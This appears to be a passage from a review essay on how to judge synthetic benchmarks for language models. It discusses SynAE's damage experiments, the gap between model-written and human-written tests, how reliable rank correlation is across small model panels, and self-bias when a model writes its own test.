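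Even this set looks varied on one measure of diversity. Its tool calls have a Vendi Score of 5.6, almost twice the 2.9 of the real T1, probably because Llama wrote the calls separately for each of the 225 copies and didn't always write the same ones. Since all the copies make the same request, this extra variety doesn't improve the test, and some of it may be mistakes.

Two of the sets in the table have nearly the same effect on the agents. The difficulty gap is 0.056 with half the tokens masked and 0.053 with one conversation filling half the set, and ranking agreement is 1.0 for both. But half the outputs in the masked set resemble nothing in T1, while nearly all the outputs in the repetitive set are realistic. A developer could repair the repetitive set in minutes by deleting the duplicates, which would leave over a hundred usable items, but the masked set needs new requests. An average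 of fidelity and diversity wouldn't show which repair each set needs, although it would rank one above the other.

A summary score works well within the oversampling series. Coverage, the Vendi Score and Attribute Diversity all fall, with a few small reversals, as the repeated conversation takes up more of T1, while precision hardly changes, so almost any weighting would put the sets in roughly the right order. A summary score is harder to use when the sets have different faults, as they usually do when a developer is choosing between two generators.

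### Coverage that holds up until the last moment

KNN-Recall drops surprisingly late as repetition increases. On BFCL, it is 0.875 with no deliberate repetition and 0.950 when 180 of the 200 items are copies of one conversation, which leaves only 21 distinct conversations. Over the same range, the Vendi Score falls from 22.1 to 1.7. Once the other 20 conversations are gone, KNN-Recall drops to 0.005.

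This is the same flaw that the garbled request at (10, 1) showed, but here it appears in real data. The 20 remaining conversations are far apart, so the circles around them are large and contain most of the real ones. ACP behaves the same way, with a recall of 0.962 at 90% repetition and 0.019 at 100%. On T1, recall declines more gradually, to 0.489 at 90%. A developer who relied on KNN-Recall to detect gaps in coverage could therefore miss very serious ones. Averaging it with precision wouldn't help, because precision is also close to 1 in all these sets.

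### A planning benchmark with one question

For oversampling, Wang and colleagues publish Validity Rates alongside the other measures only on ACP:

| Share of ACP taken up by one question | Validity Rate | Difficulty gap | Ranking agreement | KNN-Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.827 | 0.044 | 1.0 | 0.988 |
| 50% | 0.565 | 0.206 | 1.0 | 0.981 |
| 90% | 0.323 | 0.403 | 1.0 | 0.969 |
| 100% | 0.242 | 0.455 | 1.0 | 0.969 |

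The difficulty gap grows tenfold while ranking agreement stays perfect. At the bottom of the table, the agents' success rates are wrong by 45.5 percentage points on average. A developer could still use such a test to find the best of these three agents, but not to promise customers a success rate.

Validity fell because of which question happened to be repeated. Repetition itself can't make an answer wrong. The judge accepted 24.2% of the 260 items when all of them were the same question, and the rates at intermediate levels of repetition are close to a weighted average of the rates at the two extremes. At the halfway point, for example, that average is 53.5%, and the judge accepted 56.5%. If Wang and colleagues had repeated a question whose answers the judge always accepts, the same damage would have raised the Validity Rate. The size of the difficulty gap also depends on which question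 is repeated.

The 24.2% acceptance rate is odd because a consistent judge would accept either all 260 items or none if they all had the same question and answer. Either the judge was inconsistent or the answers varied. The precision of 0.969 suggests that the answers varied, since exact copies of a real item would score 1.

### Undamaged versions that disagree

Each series begins with a control version that has no deliberate damage, but the controls give different results on ACP. With no tokens masked, the Validity Rate is 0.627 and ranking agreement is 0.5. With no questions repeated, the figures are 0.827 and 1.0. The 20-point difference in Validity Rate is far larger than the effect of masking 90% of the tokens, which lowers the rate from 0.627 to 0.600.

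ACP's own answers are provably correct, so they did not cause the problem. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024) generated the questions in *ACPBench* from formal descriptions of 13 planning domains, such as a ferry that carries one car at a time. Wang and colleagues use two of the seven kinds of question: whether an action is possible in a given situation, and whether a statement will be true after an action. Software can compute the answers to both kinds from the formal description.

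The two remaining explanations for the rate of 0.627 are that the judge, Mistral 7B Instruct, can't solve the problems, or that Llama wrote new answers and got many wrong. Kokel and colleagues tested both model families on these two kinds of yes-or-no question, where guessing gets 50%. Mistral 7B Instruct got 63.1% and 61.5% right, and Llama 3.1 8B got 65.4% and 63.9%. A judge as accurate as Mistral would accept about 62% of correct answers, and a perfect judge would accept about 65% of Llama's answers, so either explanation could account for the rate.

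The weak judge is the more likely explanation. In blank filling on ACP, the model receives the benchmark's answer in its prompt and has to complete a question to match it. The guide to SynAE's code marks the step that writes new outputs as applying to T1 only. If Llama had written the answers and Mistral had judged them, with independent errors, the judge would have accepted only about 54%. Kokel and colleagues let the models reason before answering, which SynAE's judge may not do, so the close match may be partly luck. None of this explains the 0.827. The version with no repeated question is evidently not an exact copy of ACP, because its questions differ in length from the originals and its FID is 5.2 instead of 0.

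BFCL has a similar problem. With no tokens masked, every resemblance measure is perfect, but the difficulty gap is already 0.146. The gap is only 0.108 when the set is one BFCL conversation repeated 200 times, which is unlikely to be a better guide to agents' success rates than a copy of BFCL. The blank-filling series therefore probably has a built-in error of about 15 points, and only the rise above that, to 0.250 at 90% masking, reflects the damage.

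The tool-call measures on BFCL also seem to reflect a change in who wrote the calls. The calls are the benchmark's own when no tokens are masked and a model's at every other masking level. The 2-step planning distance rises from 0 with no tokens masked to 0.684 with 10% masked, but only to 0.760 with 90% masked. The change of author explains this pattern better than masking does.

On ACP, by contrast, some measures don't change with masking. With 90% of tokens masked, FID is 0.000, KNN-Precision is 0.996, KNN-Recall is 1.000 and the Vendi Score is 10.822, all identical to three decimal places to their values before masking. These measures must have been computed on text that blank filling didn't alter, presumably the description of the planning problem, since the model fills gaps only in the question. Key Node Dependency, which compares the question with its description, rises from 0.011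 to 0.176. A perfect score may therefore mean only that the damage was in a part of the item the measure didn't cover.

### More varied wording, fewer kinds of request

SynAE's main example of a trade-off also uses blank filling. Wang and colleagues find that masking more tokens lowers fidelity but raises diversity, while oversampling lowers both. They take this as evidence that no single category of measures is enough.

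Fidelity clearly falls on T1, where output precision drops from 1 to 0.240 at 90% masking. Whether diversity rises depends on the measure. The Vendi Score rises from 9.8 to 25.0, but Attribute Diversity, computed over pairs of city and attraction type, is nearly flat until half the tokens are masked and then falls from 4.22 to 2.55. Expressed as an effective number of kinds of request, Attribute Diversity falls from 71 in the undamaged data to 13. In the set written with no words from T1, that number is 2.3, but the Vendi Score is more than twice that of the real data.

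The masking hides the city and the attraction type along with everything else. The model probably replaces them with the same few values, while the rest of the conversation becomes less like the original. Any such change raises the Vendi Score, even if the new text is nonsense. Attribute Diversity is the better measure for a developer who wants to test neglected cities, and using it would mean rejecting the set that the Vendi Score ranks highest.

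If Wang and colleagues had measured diversity by Attribute Diversity alone, heavy masking and heavy repetition would each have lowered both fidelity and diversity, and the trade-off they reported would have disappeared on T1. Even a score for diversity alone combines two measures that can move in opposite directions, so this result doesn't justify a single overall score. Oversampling alone wouldn't have revealed the conflict, because it lowers both measures to their minimum.

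### More examples, and better scores on some measures

Wang and colleagues also compared SynAE with simpler measures, using in-context generation on T1. In the table, vocabulary overlap is an F1 score for the words that the real and synthetic sets share. The last four columns show results for sets that the model generated from the same examples every time.

| Examples shown (k) | Vocabulary overlap (higher is better) | FID (lower) | KNN-Precision (higher) | KNN-Recall (higher) | Attribute Match (lower) | Difficulty gap (lower) |
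|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 204 | 0.044 | 0.164 | 0.746 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 166 | 0.067 | 0.311 | 0.645 | 0.076 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 132 | 0.311 | 0.271 | 0.866 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 108 | 0.369 | 0.524 | 0.875 | 0.124 |

Vocabulary overlap, FID and two other simple measures, of word frequencies and text length, improve at every step. But recall dips at three examples, Attribute Match ends worse than it began, and the difficulty gap almost quadruples. Wang and colleagues therefore call it misleading to conclude from the simple measures that more examples always help.

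The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on oversampling. A test made of 225 copies of one conversation is clearly bad, but nobody knows which value of k makes the best test, so the experiment shows that the metrics disagree without showing which are wrong. FID falls on both sides of the disagreement because it is also one of SynAE's own fidelity measures. Precision also improves with each added example, and Attribute Diversity rises from 0.84 to 3.69. The tables give one result per setting and no spread across repeated runs, so the dip in recall might come from the particular three examples the model saw.

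Varying the examples had a clearer effect. On BFCL, with one example, KNN-Recall rose as expected, from 0.175 when the model was given the same example every time to 0.760 when it was given a random one.

The difficulty gap is the most misleading number in the table. The set written without examples has the smallest gap of any altered version of T1 in these experiments, 0.033, although its precision is 0.044, it contains about two kinds of request, and its ranking agreement is only 0.5. The set with one conversation throughout has the largest gap, 0.183, and perfect ranking agreement. A developer choosing between these two sets would pick the first if they used the difficulty gap and the second if they used ranking agreement, and would get a bad test either way. A small gap can easily be a coincidence, because unrelated tasks can be about as hard as the real ones.

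### Three agents and four possible values

For three agents, Spearman's formula reduces to 1 − Σd²/4. Without ties, Σd² can only be 0, 2, 6 or 8, so ranking agreement can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Across the three benchmarks, Wang and colleagues report it for 60 different sets, counting the undamaged ones. It is 1 for 22 of them, 0.5 for 35 and 0 for three. (A value of 0 is possible only with a tie, for instance when the agents that come first and last on the real tasks get equal scores on the synthetic ones.)

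Ranking agreement takes too few distinct values to track gradual damage. On T1, as masking rises from 0% to 100%, it is 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Perfect agreement would occur by chance one time in six.

The usual remedy is to test more systems. If the order on the synthetic tasks is random, the standard deviation of Spearman's correlation for n systems is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.71 for three systems, 0.33 for ten and 0.27 for fifteen. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) studied agreement among dozens of existing benchmarks. With few models, the standard deviation of the agreement between two benchmarks approached 0.25. The correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the number of models. They advise using at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range of quality.

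Perlitz and colleagues also found that agreement is lower among models of similar strength, and that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three. SynAE's agents have one, four and eight billion parameters, so they differ widely in strength. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement on T1 to the stronger models staying ahead even when the synthetic tasks change. Agreement measured on these three agents is therefore a poor guide for a developer with the harder problem of choosing between two leading agents.

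Later papers compare more models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models. The eight reliable tests had an average correlation of only 0.25, and seven different models came first on at least one of the nine. Fifteen models are enough to distinguish such weak agreement from strong agreement, whereas three would be too few. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at a company. Its ranking of 12 models has a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, and a permutation test puts the probability of getting so high a value by chance at 0.0002. But leaving out two changes at American banks lowers the correlation to 0.73.

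A ranking leaves out some information even when it includes more systems. *YourBench* (2025), a tool that writes test questions from documents, produced new versions of seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. Eight models ranked in the same order on the new questions as on the old ones, which had a 1 in 40,320 probability of happening by chance. But across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation between old and new scores was just 0.38, so the new test was a poor guide to how well a given model did in a given subject.

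### Damaged health records

In *OmniSynth*, Zhu, Doremus and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to tables of health data, with a more careful design. They took two datasets, one on diabetes and one on emergency-department admissions, and created up to 15 versions of each, including an exact copy and versions with added noise, values deleted at random or by a rule, and columns shuffled or scaled. They generated each version 100 times at each of three sample sizes to see how much the scores varied by chance, which SynAE's tables don't show.

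OmniSynth computes 18 measures, rescales them from 0 to 1 and averages them into four scores: fidelity, similarity of missing values, usefulness for prediction, and privacy. It then averages those four into one composite score, with equal weights by default. None of the four corresponds to validity or to diversity within the synthetic set, so the study provides evidence about how averages behave, not about the three criteria.

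The average fidelity score fell as the noise increased, and the average score for missing values fell as Zhu and colleagues deleted 10%, 20% and then 30% of the values. These results support summary scores, because they show that an average can track severity well for one kind of damage at a time in one dataset.

The individual measures were less reliable. One compares the correlations between pairs of variables in the real and synthetic data. Zhu and colleagues built a scenario to test it by making two variables correlate, but the measure hardly changed. A likely reason is that it averages over all pairs. Ten variables make 45 pairs, so a change of 0.5 in the correlation of one pair moves the average by only 0.011. Another measure, new in OmniSynth, was meant to compare the reasons why values are missing. It scored essentially 0 in every scenario with missing values, because the original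 data had no missing values to compare with. Such a measure can't affect which set ranks higher, but with equal weights it would cap the average of its group of four measures at 0.75.

The exact copy has ideal fidelity and the worst possible privacy, so a composite score that includes both will average two opposite extremes. The privacy score fell as noise increased, although noisier records should be harder to trace to a person. Zhu and colleagues haven't yet tested how much the composite depends on its weights.

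They also found that the same damage produced different scores in the two datasets. For example, deleting 10% of the values lowered the scores of the diabetes data and the emergency data by different amounts. They therefore recommend using the scores only to compare synthetic versions of the same dataset. The tests on artificial points led to the same warning.

Deliberate damage to medical text also lowers some measures much more than others. *CTest-Metric* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted errors into reports on CT scans. At the highest error level, BERTScore, which compares texts by their embeddings, fell by about 0.02, while GREEN, which checks for clinical errors, fell by 0.61. At the lowest level GREEN fell by only 0.08, so the difference between the two measures was much smaller.

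### Planted faults and natural ones

These experiments are informative only if the planted faults resemble those that generators produce on their own. Software engineers, who have the longest experience with this question, plant small faults called mutants in programs to find out whether a set of tests catches them. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites strong evidence that mutants in ordinary software behave like real bugs, but describes this as untested for deep-learning systems. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutations may include too many simple arithmetic or logic errors and too few faults in algorithm design.

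Invalidation in SynAE has the same weakness. A model that writes its own answer key is more likely to produce an answer that is nearly right, such as a filter that includes flights at exactly $500 when the customer asked for flights under $500. A judge that catches every planted error could still miss most errors of this kind.

Planted faults also need checking. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), researchers inserted errors into scientific papers and audited 40 of those errors by hand. They judged 33 to be real, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. If T1's planted faults had been of that quality, a perfect judge's Validity Rate would have fallen by less than one point for each 1% of items altered. It fell by about one point, which suggests that nearly all the planted faults were real.

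The amount of damage also matters. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) spreads 12 planted errors over three copies of each paper so that no copy has an unrealistic number, but it cautions that its mix of errors may not match the natural one. SynAE's most striking results come from much heavier damage, such as repeating the same conversation 225 times, which no competent generator would do, or masking 90% of the tokens, which leaves little of the original.

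Each manipulation is also meant to cause one main kind of fault, so some disagreement between the measures is to be expected. In-context generation is the closest of the four to what developers do, and its results are more favourable to a single score. Of the six T1 sets written from examples, the one based on five random examples had the highest precision, the highest Attribute Diversity and the best Key Node Dependency, and it was among the best on coverage. Many reasonable averages of those measures would have ranked it first, although it also had the largest difficulty gap of the six.

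## Model-written benchmarks compared with human-written ones

Planted faults only approximate the ones that generators produce on their own. To study natural faults, researchers can have a model write a benchmark to the same specification as a human-written one, then test the same systems on both. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) did this for two reading tests in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*. CondaQA tests whether a system understands negation in a passage, and DROP tests whether it can count, compare and calculate with quantities in a passage.

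### Getting GPT-4-Turbo to follow the guidelines

Gill and colleagues call an item valid if it follows the benchmark's guidelines for writers. A CondaQA question, for example, must be about an implication of the negated statement, so one that only restates the negation is invalid even if its answer key is correct. They dealt with the correctness of the answers separately.

The researchers first gave GPT-4-Turbo the original crowdworkers' instructions, and one author checked 16 questions per prompt. No prompt produced more than 4 valid questions out of 16 for CondaQA or 10 out of 16 for DROP. Validity rose when they generated eight questions per passage and kept the first that passed a series of checks, each made by another call to a language model. The best prompts then produced 13 valid questions out of 16 for CondaQA and 16 out of 16 for DROP, but on samples of over a hundred questions,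 the rates were only 72.8% and 88.7%. Such a drop is normal when the best of several prompts is chosen using samples of only 16 questions.

Little of the work on prompts carried over between DROP and CondaQA. Adding examples of different kinds of reasoning to the prompt raised the number of valid DROP questions from 7 to 12 out of 16, but doing the same for CondaQA cut the number from 13 to 6.

The model also had to write edits, which test whether a system understands a passage. CondaQA asks each question about four versions of a passage: the original, a paraphrase, one that changes what is negated, and one that removes the negation. For example, if the original says a fire destroyed everything a musician owned except a guitar and a car, a version that changes what is negated might say the guitar burned too, so he can no longer play it. Between 88.6% and 98.2% of the generated CondaQA edits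 were valid. For DROP, only 65.0% of the edits meant to add a reasoning step to a question were valid.

### What 16 researchers preferred

Gill and colleagues then showed 16 language researchers pairs of human-written and generated items, without revealing which was which, and asked which followed the guidelines better. For five of the six kinds of item, the researchers preferred the generated version more often than the human-written one. The margins for questions were small, 11 to 10 for CondaQA and 8 to 6 for DROP, and the rest were ties. Among generated questions that both the researcher and an author considered valid, the margins grew to 8 to 3 and 7 to 1. The unfiltered numbers are fairer, because this filter removes weak generated questions but leaves weak human ones in.

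Gill and colleagues rejected 13 of the 31 human-written CondaQA questions as invalid, and 11 of the 31 generated ones. They think the generated questions looked better because they were simpler and kept closely to the definitions, while human writers interpreted the guidelines more freely.

Model judges can also rank model-written problems above human-written ones. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two of them ranked mathematics and physics problems for clarity, well-posedness and depth of reasoning. On average, both placed the model-written problems above those from HLE, a human-written benchmark of very hard exam questions. A developer who reads a synthetic test, or has a model read it, may therefore not notice if something is missing.

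### Valid but easier

To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept only generated items that one author judged valid. Three paid annotators answered each question, which was kept in the test if at least two agreed on the answer. People therefore supplied the answer keys for the generated versions, so wrong keys are unlikely to explain much of the difference in scores.

Five models took both versions. Each table cell gives the score on the human-written version first, then the score on the generated version. A bundle counts as correct only if the model answers the question correctly for all four passages. The two bundle columns differ only in whether the model received the four passages in one chat or in separate chats.

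| Model | CondaQA accuracy | CondaQA bundles, one chat | CondaQA bundles, separate chats | DROP F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 / 79.7 | 39.5 / 45.5 | 27.9 / 36.4 | 59.3 / 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 / 84.1 | 37.2 / 47.7 | 20.9 / 34.1 | 61.7 / 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 / 83.1 | 41.9 / 52.3 | 39.5 / 40.9 | 74.3 / 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 / 81.4 | 51.2 / 36.4 | 27.9 / 27.3 | 50.5 / 74.6 |
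| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 / 76.3 | 39.5 / 38.6 | 25.6 / 25.6 | 57.9 / 75.8 |

Although the generated questions were highly valid, they were easier than the human-written ones. All five models scored higher on them, by an average of 6.8 points on CondaQA and 20.8 on DROP.

The human-written CondaQA questions are longer than the generated ones, averaging 27 words against 18. For example, one passage mentions that adult manatees have no incisors, canines or premolars. The human-written question is whether an unidentified skull with premolars could be an adult manatee's, while the generated question is just whether a canine tooth could come from an adult manatee.

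The gap of 20.8 points on DROP probably overstates how much easier the generated questions are. The comparison used only human-written questions for which an earlier project had written edits, and these are unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them, but 83.1 on a sample of 1,000 questions from the DROP test set and 84.8 on the generated questions. Gill and colleagues considered whether the large share of numerical answers made the human sample hard, but rejected this explanation because the generated questions had an even larger share. For CondaQA, the models they checked did about as well on the small sample as on the full development set, so its smaller gap is better evidence that generated questions are easier.

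### Five models and an unstable order

When each CondaQA bundle is presented in one chat, Llama-3.3 ranks first on the human-written version and last on the generated one. The rank correlation between the two versions is about −0.36, so models that rank higher on one tend to rank lower on the other. Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic benchmarks can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

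Five models are too few for that conclusion. If the two rankings were unrelated, the correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.5, so −0.36 could easily occur by chance. The scores are also very close: the percentages imply 43 human-written bundles, and only two bundles separate second place from last. The correlation was about +0.62 when the same models answered the same questions with each passage in its own chat.

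On DROP, the five models rank in the same order by F1 on both versions, which would happen by chance one time in 120, but DROP also has the larger difficulty gap. CondaQA has the smaller gap, but its correlation on accuracy is −0.30. Which benchmark the model reproduced better therefore depends on the measure of fidelity. Averaging the two measures would hide the fact that the model-written DROP is better for choosing a model and the model-written CondaQA is better for predicting its score.

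### The case for judging a benchmark by its rankings

Many researchers think the main use of a benchmark is choosing a model. Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) argue in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* that a synthetic test with the wrong scores can still be valuable if it ranks the methods correctly. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, call ranking stability a more important measure than agreement in accuracy.

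There is a good argument for going further and using ranking agreement as the only test. Human-written benchmarks have no single true level of difficulty either. GPT-4o, for example, scored 61.7 on one sample of DROP and 83.1 on another. Anyone choosing between models can ignore a shift that raises every score equally. Wrong answer keys, unnatural wording and missing topics affect the choice only if they help some models more than others, and then they should change the order. If the order stays the same, the faults didn't affect the decision. On this view, ranking agreement can replace validity, fidelity and diversity, and it measures the result the developer cares about instead of properties of the text that may not affect it.

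The argument works only if agreement is usually high and the models in the comparison behave like the ones the developer will test later. Maheshwari and colleagues provide some early evidence on the first condition. They used six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, to generate synthetic versions of six datasets, then ran the same models on the real and synthetic data. The tasks were intent detection (working out what a user wants), rating how similar two sentences are, and entity recognition (marking names in a text and classifying what they refer to).

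They measured the error in scores as the mean squared difference between a model's real and synthetic results. The third column below gives the square root, which is easier to interpret. The synthetic scores are averages over the data from all six generators.

| Dataset and task | Measure | Typical error in score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS, intent detection | F1 | under 7 points | 0.94 |
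| ATIS, intent detection | F1 | 24 points | 0.94 |
| Headlines, sentence similarity | Correlation with human ratings | 20 points | 0.83 |
| Tweet-News, sentence similarity | Correlation with human ratings | 17 points | 0.83 |
| Literature, entity recognition | F1, exact match | under 7 points | 0.77 |
| Literature, entity recognition | F1, partial match | under 7 points | 0.60 |
| Politics, entity recognition | F1, exact match | 14 points | 0.71 |
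| Politics, entity recognition | F1, partial match | 14 points | 0.20 |

The synthetic version of ATIS, a set of questions about flights, illustrates the ranking argument. Its scores are off by 24 points, but it ranks the models almost perfectly. For entity recognition, the score errors are smaller but the ranking is less reliable, the same reversal as between DROP and CondaQA. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the weaker rankings to the difficulty of the task, since a model has to find several names in each text rather than give one answer.

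For the political texts, the correlation is 0.71 if a name must match exactly and 0.20 if a partial match counts, with the same data and models. So ranking agreement depends on the matching rule as well as the synthetic set. With six models, the correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.45 if the two rankings were unrelated, so many of the differences in the last column may be noise.

### Larger panels and newer models

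Majurski and Matuszek took 100 passages from each of 12 question-answering datasets and had a language model write a question from each passage. They then tested 13 models on these questions without showing them the passages. With questions from a mixture of generators, the rank correlation between the models' scores on the generated and human-written questions was 0.91 for multiple choice but only 0.61 for open-ended questions. Across individual generators, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.92 for multiple choice.

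The 0.91 figure is based on each model's average over all 12 datasets, so the ranking of models could still be wrong on any one of them. A language model had also rewritten most of the human questions to make sense without the passage, and had written the wrong options for multiple choice. This may have made the human set more similar to the synthetic one.

In a second experiment, Majurski and Matuszek generated questions from open textbooks to replicate six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The rank correlation between model scores on the generated and original questions was 0.83, which is impressive because the textbooks and the original questions don't cover the same topics. But when they reviewed 120 generated questions, they found only 111 completely accurate, so about 7.5% were faulty even though the models were ranked in mostly the right order.

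*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) provides probably the best evidence for the ranking argument, though for a different kind of system. It contains 62,899 model-written documents labelled with Library of Congress subjects, and it tests mostly embedding models on sorting and finding them. The collection is designed not to resemble a real library. Subject, genre and audience vary independently, which produces oddities such as professional sermons about networks and biotechnology. Even so, the models' order on SHELF correlated at 0.870 with their order on passages from Project Gutenberg, a collection of public-domain books, and at 0.765 with their order on real catalogue records, although the scores themselves did not transfer.

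Bommarito also found that 19.1% of the SHELF documents name their own subject class in their first 200 words, compared with 6.1% of the Gutenberg passages. This is one reason why scores on the synthetic documents were inflated. Deleting such label words lowered scores by about 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 on Gutenberg, but hardly changed the order of the models. If the ranking argument is right, a developer can ignore this kind of fault.

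SHELF also shows that a correlation measured on a small panel of models can change as more are added. The correlation between two of its own tasks was 0.450 when only nine models had finished and 0.815 with all 24. The first nine were also not a random sample, because most were cheap, small models.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models grade flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, using grades from 0 to 7. People planted the errors in one set of 48 solutions, and Claude Opus 4.6 planted them in another. The models' agreement with the reference grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.07 lower on the human-made set, so the synthetic set was again easier. The models' results on the two sets had a correlation of 0.89.

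The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did much worse on the synthetic set than on the human-made one. It was also the best grader on the human-made set among the four models that Ospanov and colleagues compared in most detail. Scores on the two sets can therefore correlate highly across the whole panel even when the synthetic set gives a misleading score to a model that a developer would most want to find. Both sets contain deliberately planted errors, and the generator had the reference solution, the marking scheme and a human example, so the difference might be larger for natural mistakes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports a substantial gap between model judges' performance on synthetic solutions and on real students' reasoning.

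The larger panels support using synthetic benchmarks for a rough ordering of models, which weakens Gill and colleagues' pessimism about rankings. But ranking agreement is not enough as the only test, because some decisions depend on the score itself. For example, a developer who requires an F1 of 80 before release would have approved three of the five models on the generated DROP questions and none on the human-written ones. Agreement on a panel can also miss a fault that favours a model outside the panel, such as the generator.

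### Models tested on their own questions

Maheshwari and colleagues measure this advantage with a bias factor. Let s(K, i) be model K's score on the test that model i wrote, and let m(i) be the mean score of all models on that test. The bias factor of K is

b(K) = [s(K, K) − m(K)] − average over i ≠ K of [s(K, i) − m(i)].

Subtracting the mean accounts for differences in difficulty between tests. Suppose K scores 80% on its own test, where the average is 70%, and typically scores 4 points above average on other models' tests. Its 10-point lead on its own test is 6 points larger than its usual lead, so its bias factor is 0.06.

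The largest average bias was 0.061, for Mixtral-8x7B, and more than half of it came from a single dataset. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that small models favour their own data and large ones don't, but only the Mixtral models in their table fit this pattern. GPT-4o shows more bias than GPT-4o-mini, and Llama-3-70B has a higher average than the smaller Llama-3-8B (−0.016 compared with −0.038). The table gives Llama-3-70B's average as −0.095, but that is the sum over six datasets.

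Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, found a clearer effect by comparing model-written benchmarks with human-written ones. On each benchmark, they divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. The model's self-bias is this ratio on the benchmark it wrote minus the ratio on the human-written one. Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. With the mathematics figure, a model that is exactly average on the human-written benchmark would score about 66% on its own benchmark when the reference models average 60%, a difference easily large enough to change its rank.

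Yuan and colleagues then isolated three possible causes. To test for style, they had each model paraphrase the human-written questions and answer them. For subject matter, they had o3-mini, in place of a human, reword and answer the model's own questions. For wrong labels, they used each model's answers as the key for the human-written questions. In mathematics, the biases were 0.021 for style, 0.025 for subject matter and 0.092 for wrong labels. These add up to more than the total bias of 0.103, so they overlap, but wrong labels, which give a model credit for repeating its own mistakes, are the largest source of bias in both subjects.

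This validity fault produces a ranking fault, which a developer might not notice until too late. Suppose that every other model in a panel keeps its place, so that ranking agreement is perfect. When the developer adds the generator to the comparison, the wrong answer keys already in the benchmark give it an undeserved lead. Ospanov and colleagues sensibly left Claude Opus 4.6 out of their comparison for fear of self-bias, so their correlation of 0.89 does not measure how Opus would have ranked.

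Gill and colleagues' results are consistent with wrong labels being the explanation. GPT-4-Turbo wrote their questions, but people wrote the answer keys. The model scored 3.0 points higher on the generated version of CondaQA than on the original, less than the average gain of 6.8. On DROP it gained 22.5 points, slightly more than the average of 20.8.

Mixing generators is the simplest remedy for self-bias. In mathematics, Yuan and colleagues lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100 by correcting individual questions and labels. Combining questions from several models lowered it to 0.022, and giving more weight to generators whose results agreed with the mixture's lowered it to 0.014. The correlation with scores on the human-written benchmark rose from 0.79 to 0.94. Much of the effect probably comes from dilution, since a model that wrote a seventh of the questions can benefit from its own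 mistakes on only a seventh of the test.

Mixing questions from several generators can't be relied on to fix faults that all the generators share. If every model writes questions that are too easy, the mixture will be too easy as well. The self-bias measure can't detect this, because dividing by the average score removes any increase that is proportionally the same for all models.

Human-written benchmarks can also give misleading rankings, however. Some models did relatively badly on nearly all the generated tests, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to contamination. In their explanation, these models had seen the human-written questions in training, which inflated their scores on those questions. When contamination makes two rankings disagree, the synthetic one may be more accurate.

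### Is difficulty a fourth criterion?

Gill and colleagues treat difficulty as separate from validity, and say that diversity and coverage remain to be tested. SynAE counts the difference in difficulty between synthetic and real tasks under fidelity, so a test that is too hard is as unfaithful as one that is too easy. But benchmark builders also want a test that strong models can't yet solve, regardless of how hard the real tasks are.

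In Majurski and Matuszek's study, every model scored close to 100% on the questions that GPT-4.1-mini wrote, so a few answers could decide the models' ranking. These questions were very long, and they suspect that the extra detail helped the models recall the answer. But the generated CondaQA questions were both shorter and easier than the human-written ones, so length alone doesn't reliably predict difficulty.

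Difficulty can be measured against real data, as coverage is, or without it, as diversity is. For a developer who is replacing customer records, difficulty is part of fidelity. The difficulty gap between the synthetic and real data should be small, so if real customers mostly make easy requests, the test should be easy too. A developer who wants to separate two strong agents needs tasks that at least one of them fails, which makes difficulty a criterion of its own. *InfoSynth* (2026) describes earlier work that also treats difficulty as its own criterion, with separate measures for novelty, difficulty and how well a test separates models, all based on models' results.

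Running models to measure question difficulty is expensive, but difficulty labels assigned without running them are unreliable. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators labelled 406 questions on Indian financial regulation as easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps. Only three of twelve models became steadily less accurate from easy to hard questions. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o wrote 385 programming problems meant to be hard, then labelled 384 of them as medium. It had labelled most of the real hard problems as easy.

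*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) scores the complexity of tests for customer-service agents separately from their consistency and coverage. A model judge counts how many of the company's rules each request conflicts with. For example, a customer might ask to remove a passenger from a booking when the airline doesn't allow it. Benchmarks written by stronger models scored higher, and the judges' counts agreed moderately to strongly with a human annotator's. But τ³-bench, which people wrote and later corrected, scored about as low as the sets generated by two small Llama models. The count captures only one source of difficulty, since a request that breaks no rule can still require a long and error-prone series of tool calls.

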